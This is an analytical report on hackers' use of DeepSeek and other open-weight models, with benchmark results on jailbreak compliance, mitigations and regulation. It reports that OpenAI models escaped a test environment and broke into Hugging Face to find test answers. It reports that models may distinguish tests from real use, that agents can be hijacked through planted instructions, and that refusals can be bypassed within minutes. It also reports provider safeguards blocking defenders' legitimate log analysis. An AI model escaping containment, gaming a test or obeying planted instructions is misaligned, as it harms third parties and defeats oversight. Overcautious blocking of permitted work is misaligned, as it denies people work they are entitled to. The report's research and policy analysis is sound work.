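China regulates public AI services more heavily than the phrase "very low guardrails" might suggest. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Providers that discover illegal use of their service must act, for example by warning the user, restricting the account or ending the service. They must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. DeepSeek's terms list nearly the same steps.

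The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and explicitly include companies that provide them through an API. A hacker in Zhuhai who uses DeepSeek's API to attack Chinese companies is one of the clearest cases they could cover.

But the duty to act against a user begins when the provider discovers the illegal activity, so a company that reviews little of its API traffic will find few cases to act on. The measures also describe at length the content a service may not produce, including content that endangers state power or national unity. A company could put most of its effort into political filtering and still be poor at recognising an attack on a server.

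Reports under these rules go to the Chinese authorities. Providers don't have to tell victims abroad or the public, so a provider could comply fully without a targeted company in Taipei ever hearing about the attack. Reporting to the authorities may help when an independent hacker attacks Chinese businesses, but when the hackers work for the state, a report might go to the government that employs them.

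*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the American think tank CSIS, notes that DeepSeek stores user data in China, where Chinese intelligence agencies can reach it. CSIS is mainly worried about foreign users' privacy, but the same arrangement could affect how state-linked hackers choose to run the model. A group that works for a Chinese agency has little to fear from logs that only its own government can demand, so it has less reason than other hackers to pay for a private server. An independent hacker in China takes a bigger risk by using DeepSeek's API, but the one in Zhuhai still used it.

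### Does DeepSeek enforce its rules against hackers?

DeepSeek does not appear to have published a threat report or announced a ban on a hacker, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish such cases regularly. DeepSeek could still be banning hackers, because companies can ban users without telling anyone, and Chinese rules give it no reason to tell foreign researchers.

DeepSeek has written rules against hacking, the legal power to enforce them and, at least for R1, a filter that is supposed to catch requests for hacking advice. There is no public evidence that any hacker has lost an account as a result. The May session is better evidence that these controls are weak than the lack of announced bans, because it shows an agent working through an attack while using DeepSeek's online service.

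DeepSeek could clear up much of this by publishing how many accounts it closes for hacking and saying whether it reviews API traffic. It could also explain what happened to the account in Unit 42's case. It can probably identify that account if the account's key was among those on the exposed server. A reply that it had closed the account in May would be enough to change how we judge the company.

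### Do other cases show the route?

Two other investigations from the summer of 2026 had similarly rich material, but neither establishes how the hackers reached a DeepSeek model.

In *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), Hunt.io gives its own account of the operation on the 13 servers in Hong Kong. Its researchers found hundreds of files of AI output from sessions between 8 and 12 June. They say Claude Code ran commands and kept sessions going, while DeepSeek-v4-pro was the underlying model that did the reasoning. The hackers scanned more than 5,890 government systems in ten countries and copied a database with the names and national ID numbers of Thai government employees.

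Hunt.io calls this a "two-model split", but Claude Code is an agent framework, not a model. The simplest reading is that Claude Code was sending its prompts to DeepSeek's model.

The hackers probably used a hosted copy of V4-Pro, given the hardware the model needs. Hunt.io describes machines that delivered malware, scanned networks and controlled infected computers, but none that ran a large model. If the copy was hosted, DeepSeek or one of the many other companies that offer V4-Pro could have monitored the prompts. Still, the hackers may have had a suitable server that Hunt.io did not find.

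The second investigation concerned Thailand's Ministry of Finance. In July, Hunt.io and the security researcher Bob Diachenko found three open directories containing 585 files on another server in Hong Kong. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) reports that the hackers had got into several of the ministry's systems. The hackers had told Hermes Agent to search for personnel records and ways to gain further access, and not to ask for approval before running risky commands. The researchers found no evidence that the records had left the network.

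Hunt.io does not name the model used in this attack. The attacker used Hermes, the same framework as the hacker in Zhuhai, but this does not show that DeepSeek was involved here too. Hermes works with models from many companies, and more than 140,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub by July. Hunt.io also has only low to medium confidence that the person behind the attack speaks Chinese.

| Case | Model | Route | Who was responsible |
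|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai, May 2026 | DeepSeek, version not reported | DeepSeek's own API | One person, believed to be independent |
| Hong Kong servers, June 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not reported, but probably a hosted copy | Probably hackers based in China |
| Thai finance ministry, July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Possibly a Chinese speaker |
| TeamT5's three groups, reported in August 2026 | DeepSeek, with varying certainty | Not reported | State-linked groups |

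Only the hacker in Zhuhai certainly used DeepSeek's own service. Many others probably do too because the API is cheap, including state-linked groups that trust their own government with the logs. But the known cases are a biased sample. The first three in the table came to light because hackers, or their agents, left files where anyone could read them. Hackers that careless are probably less likely than others to self-host for secrecy. A disciplined group that runs DeepSeek on its own hardware and keeps its servers closed could be just as active without appearing in such a table.

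## How readily does DeepSeek help with harmful requests compared with other models?

Unit 42's log records DeepSeek helping one hacker during one session. We can't tell from it how often the model refuses other people, or whether another model would have been stricter. To find out, researchers send several models the same harmful requests and count how many each one answers.

### How do researchers measure this?

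The basic result is a compliance rate:

compliance rate = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests sent.

Testers often send each request twice, first plainly and then disguised to get past the model's refusals, a technique called jailbreaking. The rate at which the model complies with plain requests indicates what a casual user gets, and the rate for disguised requests is closer to what a persistent hacker gets.

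A model's compliance rate can be very different for plain and disguised requests. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 3 of 30 plain requests and 27 of the same 30 when they are disguised. Its compliance rate is 10% on the plain requests and 90% on the disguised ones, and a headline could use either figure.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the Commerce Department, uses a cyber test of 30 requests. CAISI describes the method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The requests cover planning attacks, developing exploits, sabotage and evading security software. Each states a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many of the same tasks would otherwise be legitimate. CAISI then tries 30 publicly known jailbreaks and reports the one that works best on each model, so its rate for disguised requests assumes an attacker who has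 already found the most effective jailbreak. With only 30 requests, each answer changes the rate by 3.3 percentage points, and two models five points apart may be equally strict.

Testers usually use another AI model to judge what counts as an answer. CAISI's graders check for full compliance and separately measure how much relevant detail the answer contains, since a model can agree to help and then provide little of use. The best jailbreak for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, tended to make its answers less detailed.

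A model can also respond safely without refusing. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety test, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused only about 12% of the time, but the test's judges rated 76% of its responses safe and 24% unsafe. The unsafe share was 11% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 28% for Kimi-K2.5.

### CAISI's 2025 comparison

DeepSeek's reputation for weak refusals began with its R1 model. In early 2025, Fortune reported that R1 failed to block any of 50 disguised requests from researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. SecurityWeek reported that the same attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models.

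On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a broader comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests made with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The summary doesn't give the number of requests.

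Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models on requests that included phishing and malware. Ticong also writes that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using their makers' APIs. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public. In its 2026 tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and used APIs for the closed American models, with the providers' filters switched on.

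If CAISI did the same in 2025, the gap between 94% and 8% partly reflects filters that only the closed models had. The comparison is still the right one for a hacker choosing between a private copy of DeepSeek and a Claude account, but it could exaggerate the difference for someone using DeepSeek's API.

The study's most widely repeated figure is that DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. It measures agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that somebody else's AI agent reads, and the victim is the person using the agent. The figure doesn't measure how readily the models help a hacker who asks them directly.

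### How strict is V4?

CAISI's first evaluation of V4-Pro covered the model's abilities and price, but not its refusals. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. V4-Pro was also cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July and compared it with other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It concluded that GLM-5.2 seemed potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the others.

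The most direct test of V4-Pro comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model blocked every plain request, in areas including cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical and biological weapons. When they disguised the requests, it answered 98% to 100% of them in every area.

The three approaches to getting past the refusals took between about 15 minutes and two and a half hours. One was already public and had worked on DeepSeek-V3.2, but DeepSeek had evidently not trained V4-Pro to resist it. V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when requests were disguised. Struppek and colleagues do not give the number of requests, but results this close to 100% leave little doubt about the general finding.

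The researchers used DeepSeek's official API, so their result reflects any filters DeepSeek applied there as well as the model's trained refusals. They published on 11 May, four days after the session that Unit 42 recovered from the hacker in Zhuhai, so around the time of that session DeepSeek's service had no filter that could reliably stop a disguised request. Customers who switch on the "safety checks" that DeepSeek released in November may get a different result.

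### Is it because the model is Chinese, or because it is open?

CAISI's 2025 study mostly compared Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations. Testing open-weight models from both countries on the same requests would be a better comparison.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how 13 open-weight models respond to harmful requests. Reflection, an American company, developed Beam. For each of 15 kinds of harm, it used 100 conversations written by people. Some are a single request and others last several turns, and in about half the user tries to get around the model's refusals. A model passes if it refuses a harmful request or redirects the user to something safe. The table lists ten of the models. The last column comes from a separate sample of 100,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, nearly all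 of them harmless.

| Model | Developer | Harmful cyber requests refused or redirected | Ordinary prompts refused or redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Reflection (US) | 88.9% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 82.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI (US) | 81.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba (China) | 79.6% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 77.4% | 2.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 71.7% | 2.8% |
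| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 67.0% | 3.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 65.2% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 48.8% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 36.9% | 2.7% |

The American models all score above the Chinese ones, but the lowest-scoring American model, GPT-OSS-120B, leads the highest-scoring Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 Max, by less than two points. That gap could easily be chance, since the cyber category may contain as few as 70 harmful requests. The Chinese models differ from each other by over 40 points, so a hacker would learn more from knowing the specific model than from knowing its country.

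Every model in the table is open-weight, so openness doesn't explain V4's low scores either. Closed models do better still in other tests. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, tested two of them on 500 harmful cyber tasks. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 0.4% of the time with a single message and 2.4% over several turns. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 2% and 4%. According to the report, these results include the effect of the providers' filters, so they don't show that closed models are better trained to refuse.

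DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1 Flash, is much stricter than the ones before it. It refused or redirected a share of harmful cyber requests about 40 percentage points higher than V4 Flash did, a larger increase than in any of the other 14 categories. DeepSeek seems to have worked specifically on hacking requests, though it could also have improved its safety training in general. V4.1 Flash was no more likely than V4 Flash to refuse ordinary prompts. But the hackers TeamT5 described in August were using earlier models, which were probably more permissive.

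Reflection's figure for V4 Pro, 48.8%, is compatible with FAR.AI's finding that the model refused every plain request, because the tests differed. FAR.AI's first test used direct requests for serious harm, while Reflection's harmful requests include disguised ones and others with an ambiguous purpose. *Beam Model Technical Report* also counts any attempt at an answer as a failure, even if the model withholds the dangerous details. The same model can therefore refuse all, about half or almost none of the harmful requests in a test, depending on how the tester asks and what counts as refusing.

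### Do the results hold for agents?

Most of these tests use chat questions, but the hacker in Zhuhai and the operators of the Hong Kong servers had DeepSeek work through long tasks as an agent. Models that refuse harmful requests in chat often help with them when working as agents.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious chat requests, with or without a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which an agent had to turn a known flaw in browser software into a working exploit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test.

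The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. CAISI's chat requests state a malicious purpose, but an exploit-development task can look like ordinary security research, so a model that has mainly learned to recognise bad intentions may not refuse it.

Kimi K3 behaved similarly. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. TeamT5 thinks hackers avoid Kimi K3 because of its price. Kimi K3 was also stricter than both V4 models in Reflection's chat test, which might put some hackers off. But its safeguards would be a much smaller obstacle to someone running an agent, so price remains a plausible explanation.

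The best figures for DeepSeek as an agent come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models. The report tested four models on 194 directly malicious tasks, not all of them about hacking. DeepSeek V4 Flash fully refused 58.8% of the tasks, compared with 58.2% for the K2-Horizon model, 69.6% for Kimi K3 and 71.6% for GLM-5.2.

Reflection also tested agents, but left out hacking because it is hard to simulate realistically. A simulated user started with a legitimate task and gradually pushed the agent towards a harmful goal. V4 Flash complied in 52.7% of cases, V4 Pro in 13.7%, and V4.1 Flash in 4.4%, the lowest of all 13 models. Two of the American models that had scored well on chat questions, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Ultra, complied in 47.0% and 44.1% of cases.

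### When is a refusal a mistake?

Strict models also turn away legitimate users, including security testers. Reflection measured part of this problem in its own model, Beam, which refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests but answered only 70.8% of acceptable requests that sounded sensitive. The figures for ordinary prompts in the table above are a poor measure of how often models refuse legitimate security work, because few people in a random sample of chatbot users are testing networks.

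That makes DeepSeek's low refusal rate partly a choice about whom to serve. A model that refuses less often is convenient for professional testers as well as for hackers. The benefit to testers best justifies answering requests with an innocent explanation, and it doesn't excuse answering nearly all of CAISI's disguised requests, which CAISI describes as overtly malicious.

### Do the testers have an interest in the result?

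CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win. When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a good reason to read CAISI's choice of comparisons carefully. But CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests and that V4-Pro was often cheaper than its American rival, and neither finding helps the case for American models.

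Reflection competes directly with DeepSeek, and its own model, Beam, had the highest refusal rate in its test. Reflection also used the test to guide Beam's training, so Beam's score is probably too high. There is less reason to distrust the order of the other models, particularly as Reflection reports a good result for V4.1 Flash. *K2-Horizon* also reports that V4 Flash refuses less than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, although its authors' own model did no better.

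Chinese institutions also run tests, but publish less about individual companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the Chinese research institute CAICT evaluated 15 models in July 2025, including two from DeepSeek, and rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported, so they help little in comparing DeepSeek with Qwen or GLM.

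DeepSeek's own R1 paper rated the model's safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and better with the company's filter switched on. It also reported that jailbreaks made unsafe answers much more common. DeepSeek and its outside critics therefore broadly agree about R1, though "moderate" is a generous rating for a model that answered all 50 of Cisco's disguised requests. DeepSeek does not seem to have published comparable refusal rates for V4.

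### "Very low" or "almost none"?

The measurements support Charles Li's description of the models hackers could get in August as having "very low cyber guardrails". DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro had the two lowest refusal rates for harmful cyber requests among the 13 models Reflection tested. V4 Flash also refused less often than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in *K2-Horizon*'s agent tasks.

V4-Pro refused all of FAR.AI's plain requests, and even V4 Flash refused or redirected more than a third of the harmful cyber requests in Reflection's mixed test. Infobae's "practically nonexistent" is therefore wrong for plain requests. It is much closer to the truth for anyone willing to spend 15 minutes disguising a request, which a state-linked group could easily do.

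Neither phrase fits V4.1 Flash as well, at least in chat, where its score is close to those of Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-OSS-120B. But Reflection gave every model the same prewritten conversations, while CAISI looks for the jailbreak that works best on each model. V4.1 Flash may therefore comply more often when a hacker keeps trying.

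## What could limit misuse of open-weight models, and what would it cost?

DeepSeek's newest model refuses more hacking requests than the ones before it, but hackers can keep using the older models or switch to a competitor's. Whether a remedy helps therefore depends on marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what attackers could do with other tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

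Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model adds little risk if it offers only what attackers can already get cheaply elsewhere. They acknowledge that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with the alternatives. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, which releases the open-weight GLM models, and the others work for Concordia AI, which evaluated V4-Pro for DeepSeek.

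### What if DeepSeek tightened its controls tomorrow?

DeepSeek could filter and monitor its API traffic more closely. That would hinder people like the hacker in Zhuhai, who would have to find another host or rent a server. The company could also train stronger refusals into its next model, but this would not change existing copies of V4-Pro and V4-Flash.

Those copies would still be useful to hackers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, found V4-Pro about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months before it. V4-Pro refused some of the tasks, but not persistently enough to interfere with the tests.

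Rival open models are better at longer attacks. AISI also has models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines its results with those UK AISI and CAISI published for Kimi K3. The costs are estimates for a 100-million-token run at the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Average progress through the 32 steps | Cost of one run |
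|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | Step 11, similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | $46 |
| Kimi K3 | Step 17 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Similar to GLM-5.2 | About $85 |
| Most capable US models | Step 28.5 | Not reported |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company should be harder to break into.

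A hacker who lost access to every DeepSeek model could switch to the more capable GLM-5.2, but a thousand runs would cost about $46,000, compared with about $1,200 for V4-Pro. The higher price would be a serious obstacle for a lone hacker, but a state-linked group could probably afford it. Hackers wouldn't face that price immediately, because other companies would still be selling access to V4-Pro. Stricter new DeepSeek models would matter more as the old copies fell further behind, provided that DeepSeek's rivals also became stricter.

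A weakness of the comparison with other tools is that every developer can use it to justify the next release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, warns that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. As an invented example, suppose each of 20 releases makes hackers 3% more productive. No single release looks important, but together they make hackers about 80% more productive (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81).

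The result also depends on what the model is compared with. The strongest model that hackers can already use without being monitored is a better comparison than a closed model of equal ability, whose provider may notice the attack and ban them. By that measure, the first capable open model adds a lot of risk, while the tenth adds much less.

### Testing before release

A developer can test a model before release and keep the weights private if it is too dangerous. The tests need to cover how the model behaves as released and what it could do after a skilled team modifies it.

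OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. They concluded the release added only a small risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts published in February, the retrained versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability.

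Such tests are imprecise. OpenAI's researchers report uncertainties of several percentage points on some measures, especially for agents carrying out hacking tasks. They also gave the models only basic tools, and somebody may build a better agent framework a year later, when it is too late to withdraw the weights. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the results harder to trust.

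The direct cost of testing is modest for a company that can afford to train a large model. A bad result is a bigger burden, because the company then has to give up or postpone a release while its competitors publish theirs. In its December policy, DeepSeek promises to run tests with the server-side safeguards off, but there is no sign that anyone outside the company could overrule its decision to release.

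### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the text before training a model, because a hacker can remove the model's refusals more easily than teach it what it never learned.

Filtering a model's training data is among the most durable protections available. Tse and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on filtered text resisted hostile retraining far better than models whose developers added protections after training. The filtered models did just as well on unrelated tasks. The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* also describes filtering as more robust, though it considers protections for open-weight models immature overall.

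Filtering is poorly suited to preventing hacking, however. A model can help most people without information on how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a good programming assistant needs knowledge of software flaws to avoid introducing them. Removing that knowledge would make the model worse at the work customers pay for. Users can also supply missing information, for instance by letting an agent search the web.

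Developers are moving in the other direction. Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai used practice tasks to train its GLM-5.3 model specifically to find vulnerabilities. A company that sees hacking ability as a selling point is unlikely to filter it out.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have also tried to build refusals into the weights so that later changes don't remove them. The most systematic test so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), had discouraging results. It tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering.

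The researchers scored the harmfulness of each model's answers from 0 to 1, where a high score means the model complied with harmful requests specifically and convincingly. To exclude tampering that broke the model, they counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In the worst case for each model, all 21 scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, so none kept its safeguards.

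Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, so the figures don't directly measure how hard it would be to alter V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. Retraining such a large model takes more computing power and skill, but one capable team could do it and publish the result for everyone else.

New defences also tend to look better in early results than in later ones. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that their inventors often report that these defences resist thousands of steps of hostile retraining, while outside testers find that the best ones last several hundred steps.

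More ambitious ideas are further from use. Developers could train selected abilities into separate parts of a model and leave those parts out of the public release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. Others propose encrypting the weights so that the model runs only on authorised hardware. Nobody has demonstrated that on a leading model, and it would remove some of the freedom that makes open weights useful.

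### Delaying the weights

Z.ai tried a simpler measure with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It gave selected security partners access first.

Delaying the model's release is meant to let defenders use it to find and fix flaws before hackers get it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai documented 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, or about nine per project. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds before.

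A well-staffed company can probably fix nine flaws in two weeks. Volunteers who maintain a project in their spare time are much less likely to manage it, and users then have to install the fixes. After the delay, Z.ai released the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT License, so the extra protection was temporary. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

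Z.ai also said it had added safeguards against malicious requests, but in Reflection's later test, GLM-5.3 did no better than GLM-5.2 on harmful cyber requests.

Delaying release for longer would give defenders more time, at a greater commercial cost to the developer. AISI found that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That gap already gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to prepare. Waiting another six months would extend it, but the developer would then be offering customers an outdated model.

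### Monitoring by hosts

Other companies often run a model when its developer no longer does. Tse and colleagues therefore see hosting services and the websites that distribute weights as the main places left for identity checks and monitoring.

Monitoring by hosts could have helped in two of the best documented cases. The hacker in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's own API, and the operators of the Hong Kong servers probably used a hosted copy of V4-Pro. A host that noticed the hacking in either case could have closed the account and warned the targets. Few hosts publish cases, so there are no good figures on how often they catch hackers.

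Effective monitoring would cost hosts money and their customers some privacy. If only some hosts took part, hackers could move to the others.

Websites that distribute weights can remove models altered for harmful purposes. They can also ask who is downloading a model, though this does little once copies have spread. The scale makes careful checking difficult. Chinese models alone account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026).

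Researchers are also developing hidden marks that would show which model an altered copy came from, or which model wrote a piece of text. A determined person can remove these marks, but they might still help an investigator identify the model used in an attack, which TeamT5 often could not do.

### Identity checks for rented computing power

Governments could require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent enough hardware to run a large model. A group without its own hardware has to rent a large server to run V4-Pro privately, and a verified name would give investigators a lead.

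There is little direct evidence that such checks stop hackers. Hackers already use other people's accounts to reach closed models, and could rent servers the same way. A state-linked group may have a front company with genuine documents, or get hardware from the government it works for.

The threshold is also hard to set. A rule for customers who rent eight powerful chips would miss anyone who runs V4-Flash on two small desktop computers. A commenter on Hugging Face reports that four such machines can run GLM-5.2. A much lower threshold would catch more hackers, but it would make students and small companies prove their identity to rent a single chip. No identity check on rentals would affect people who buy their hardware.

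### Faster patching by defenders

Patching protects a company whichever model the hacker uses, so it doesn't depend on cooperation from DeepSeek or anyone else in China. After a developer releases a fix for a flaw, each customer is exposed for roughly

days exposed = days until the customer installs the fix − days until hackers have a working attack.

In an invented example, a company takes 30 days to install a fix. If hackers need 20 days to build an attack, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the hackers' time to two days, the exposure rises to 28 days. If the company then cuts its own time to three days, it is exposed for only one.

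In the session that Unit 42 recovered from the hacker in Zhuhai, the agent ran on a capable model with weak controls, but ordinary precautions still stopped it.

Not every organisation can install updates quickly, though. Updates sometimes break other software, so hospitals and factories test them first, and many small companies have nobody whose job it is to install them. Updates also can't fix flaws that only the hackers know about. Relying on updates moves the cost from AI companies to potential victims, who would have to pay for better security anyway but may not have the money or staff.

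### What does the law require?

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level as posing systemic risk.

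A common estimate of the computing used in training is

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold if it were trained on about 34 trillion tokens of text. Companies now train large models on tens of trillions of tokens, which puts V4-Pro close to the threshold. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and would need about 128 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so it probably falls below.

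The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, test it against hostile users, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Tse and colleagues attribute these duties to the EU's Code of Practice, but the code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Someone who substantially changes a model can also take on a provider's duties. If V4-Pro counts as a systemic-risk model, DeepSeek should have tested it for misuse before offering it in Europe in April 2026. Testing might have led to stronger refusals, but the Act does not prohibit releasing weights, and it would not have bound a group in China that ran a copy to attack Taiwan.

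The US does not appear to have a federal law that sets conditions for publishing weights. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, almost certainly doesn't cover V4-Pro, because the law applies only to models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold.

In June 2026, however, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's hacking safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). That worked because Anthropic still had the weights. By early August the US was also considering a ban on open-weight AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*). A ban could stop American companies from releasing or using such models, but hackers in China would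 still have their copies.

China's binding rules on generative AI mainly concern services for the public. They would have covered DeepSeek's API in the Zhuhai case, but not a copy that a hacker ran privately. For open models, guidance from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, recommends that developers and open-source communities tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. DeepSeek does neither in the MIT License, and the guidance is not legally binding.

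None of these rules would clearly have prevented a case TeamT5 described. Breaking into a company's computers is already a crime almost everywhere, but prosecutors have little chance of arresting hackers who work for their own government.

### The case for open models

Restricting open weights would also limit outside scrutiny and safety research that closed models cannot fully replace. CAISI can run DeepSeek's models on its own servers and measure what they do without the company's filters or permission, and anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests. With a closed model, researchers see only what the provider allows, and the provider can change the model before anyone can repeat a test. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, also requires direct access to the weights.

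Self-hosting also keeps users' data private, and the provider can't suddenly change the model or take it away. June's export controls on Anthropic's models made that second advantage a practical one, especially for companies outside the US.

Open models are often much cheaper too. On the tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for V4-Pro. At that price, a university or a small security company can do work it couldn't otherwise afford. Developers can also adapt the weights to languages and professions that large AI companies neglect, and their customers depend less on a few American firms.

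These benefits are large and go mostly to people who have nothing to do with hacking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that they may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights, as Tse and colleagues note. The argument for release is strongest for models well behind the leading ones. It is weaker for a model that gives hackers an ability they could not previously use without being watched, because the harm may fall on people who never benefited from the release.

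Defenders also need capable models, and a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made that need the most prominent argument for open weights.

### How Hugging Face used a Chinese model under attack

An autonomous AI agent got into part of Hugging Face's systems, stole login details and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Its security team then wanted to use a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

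The team first tried leading models through their providers' APIs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face does not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

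Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Hugging Face says the model helped reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen login details left the company.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. During an internal hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test.

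The case is therefore good evidence that strict refusals can obstruct defenders, but it does not show what hackers do with open models, because closed American models carried out the attack after their developer had relaxed the controls.

"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini. He argues that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, since attackers ignore the restrictions anyway. His company's business depends on open models, but his team's difficulty was real.

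David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, argued that American companies only make themselves less competitive by limiting tasks that Chinese models readily handle. In AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said more carefully that defenders are at a disadvantage if safety rules restrict them while attackers can still get capable models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

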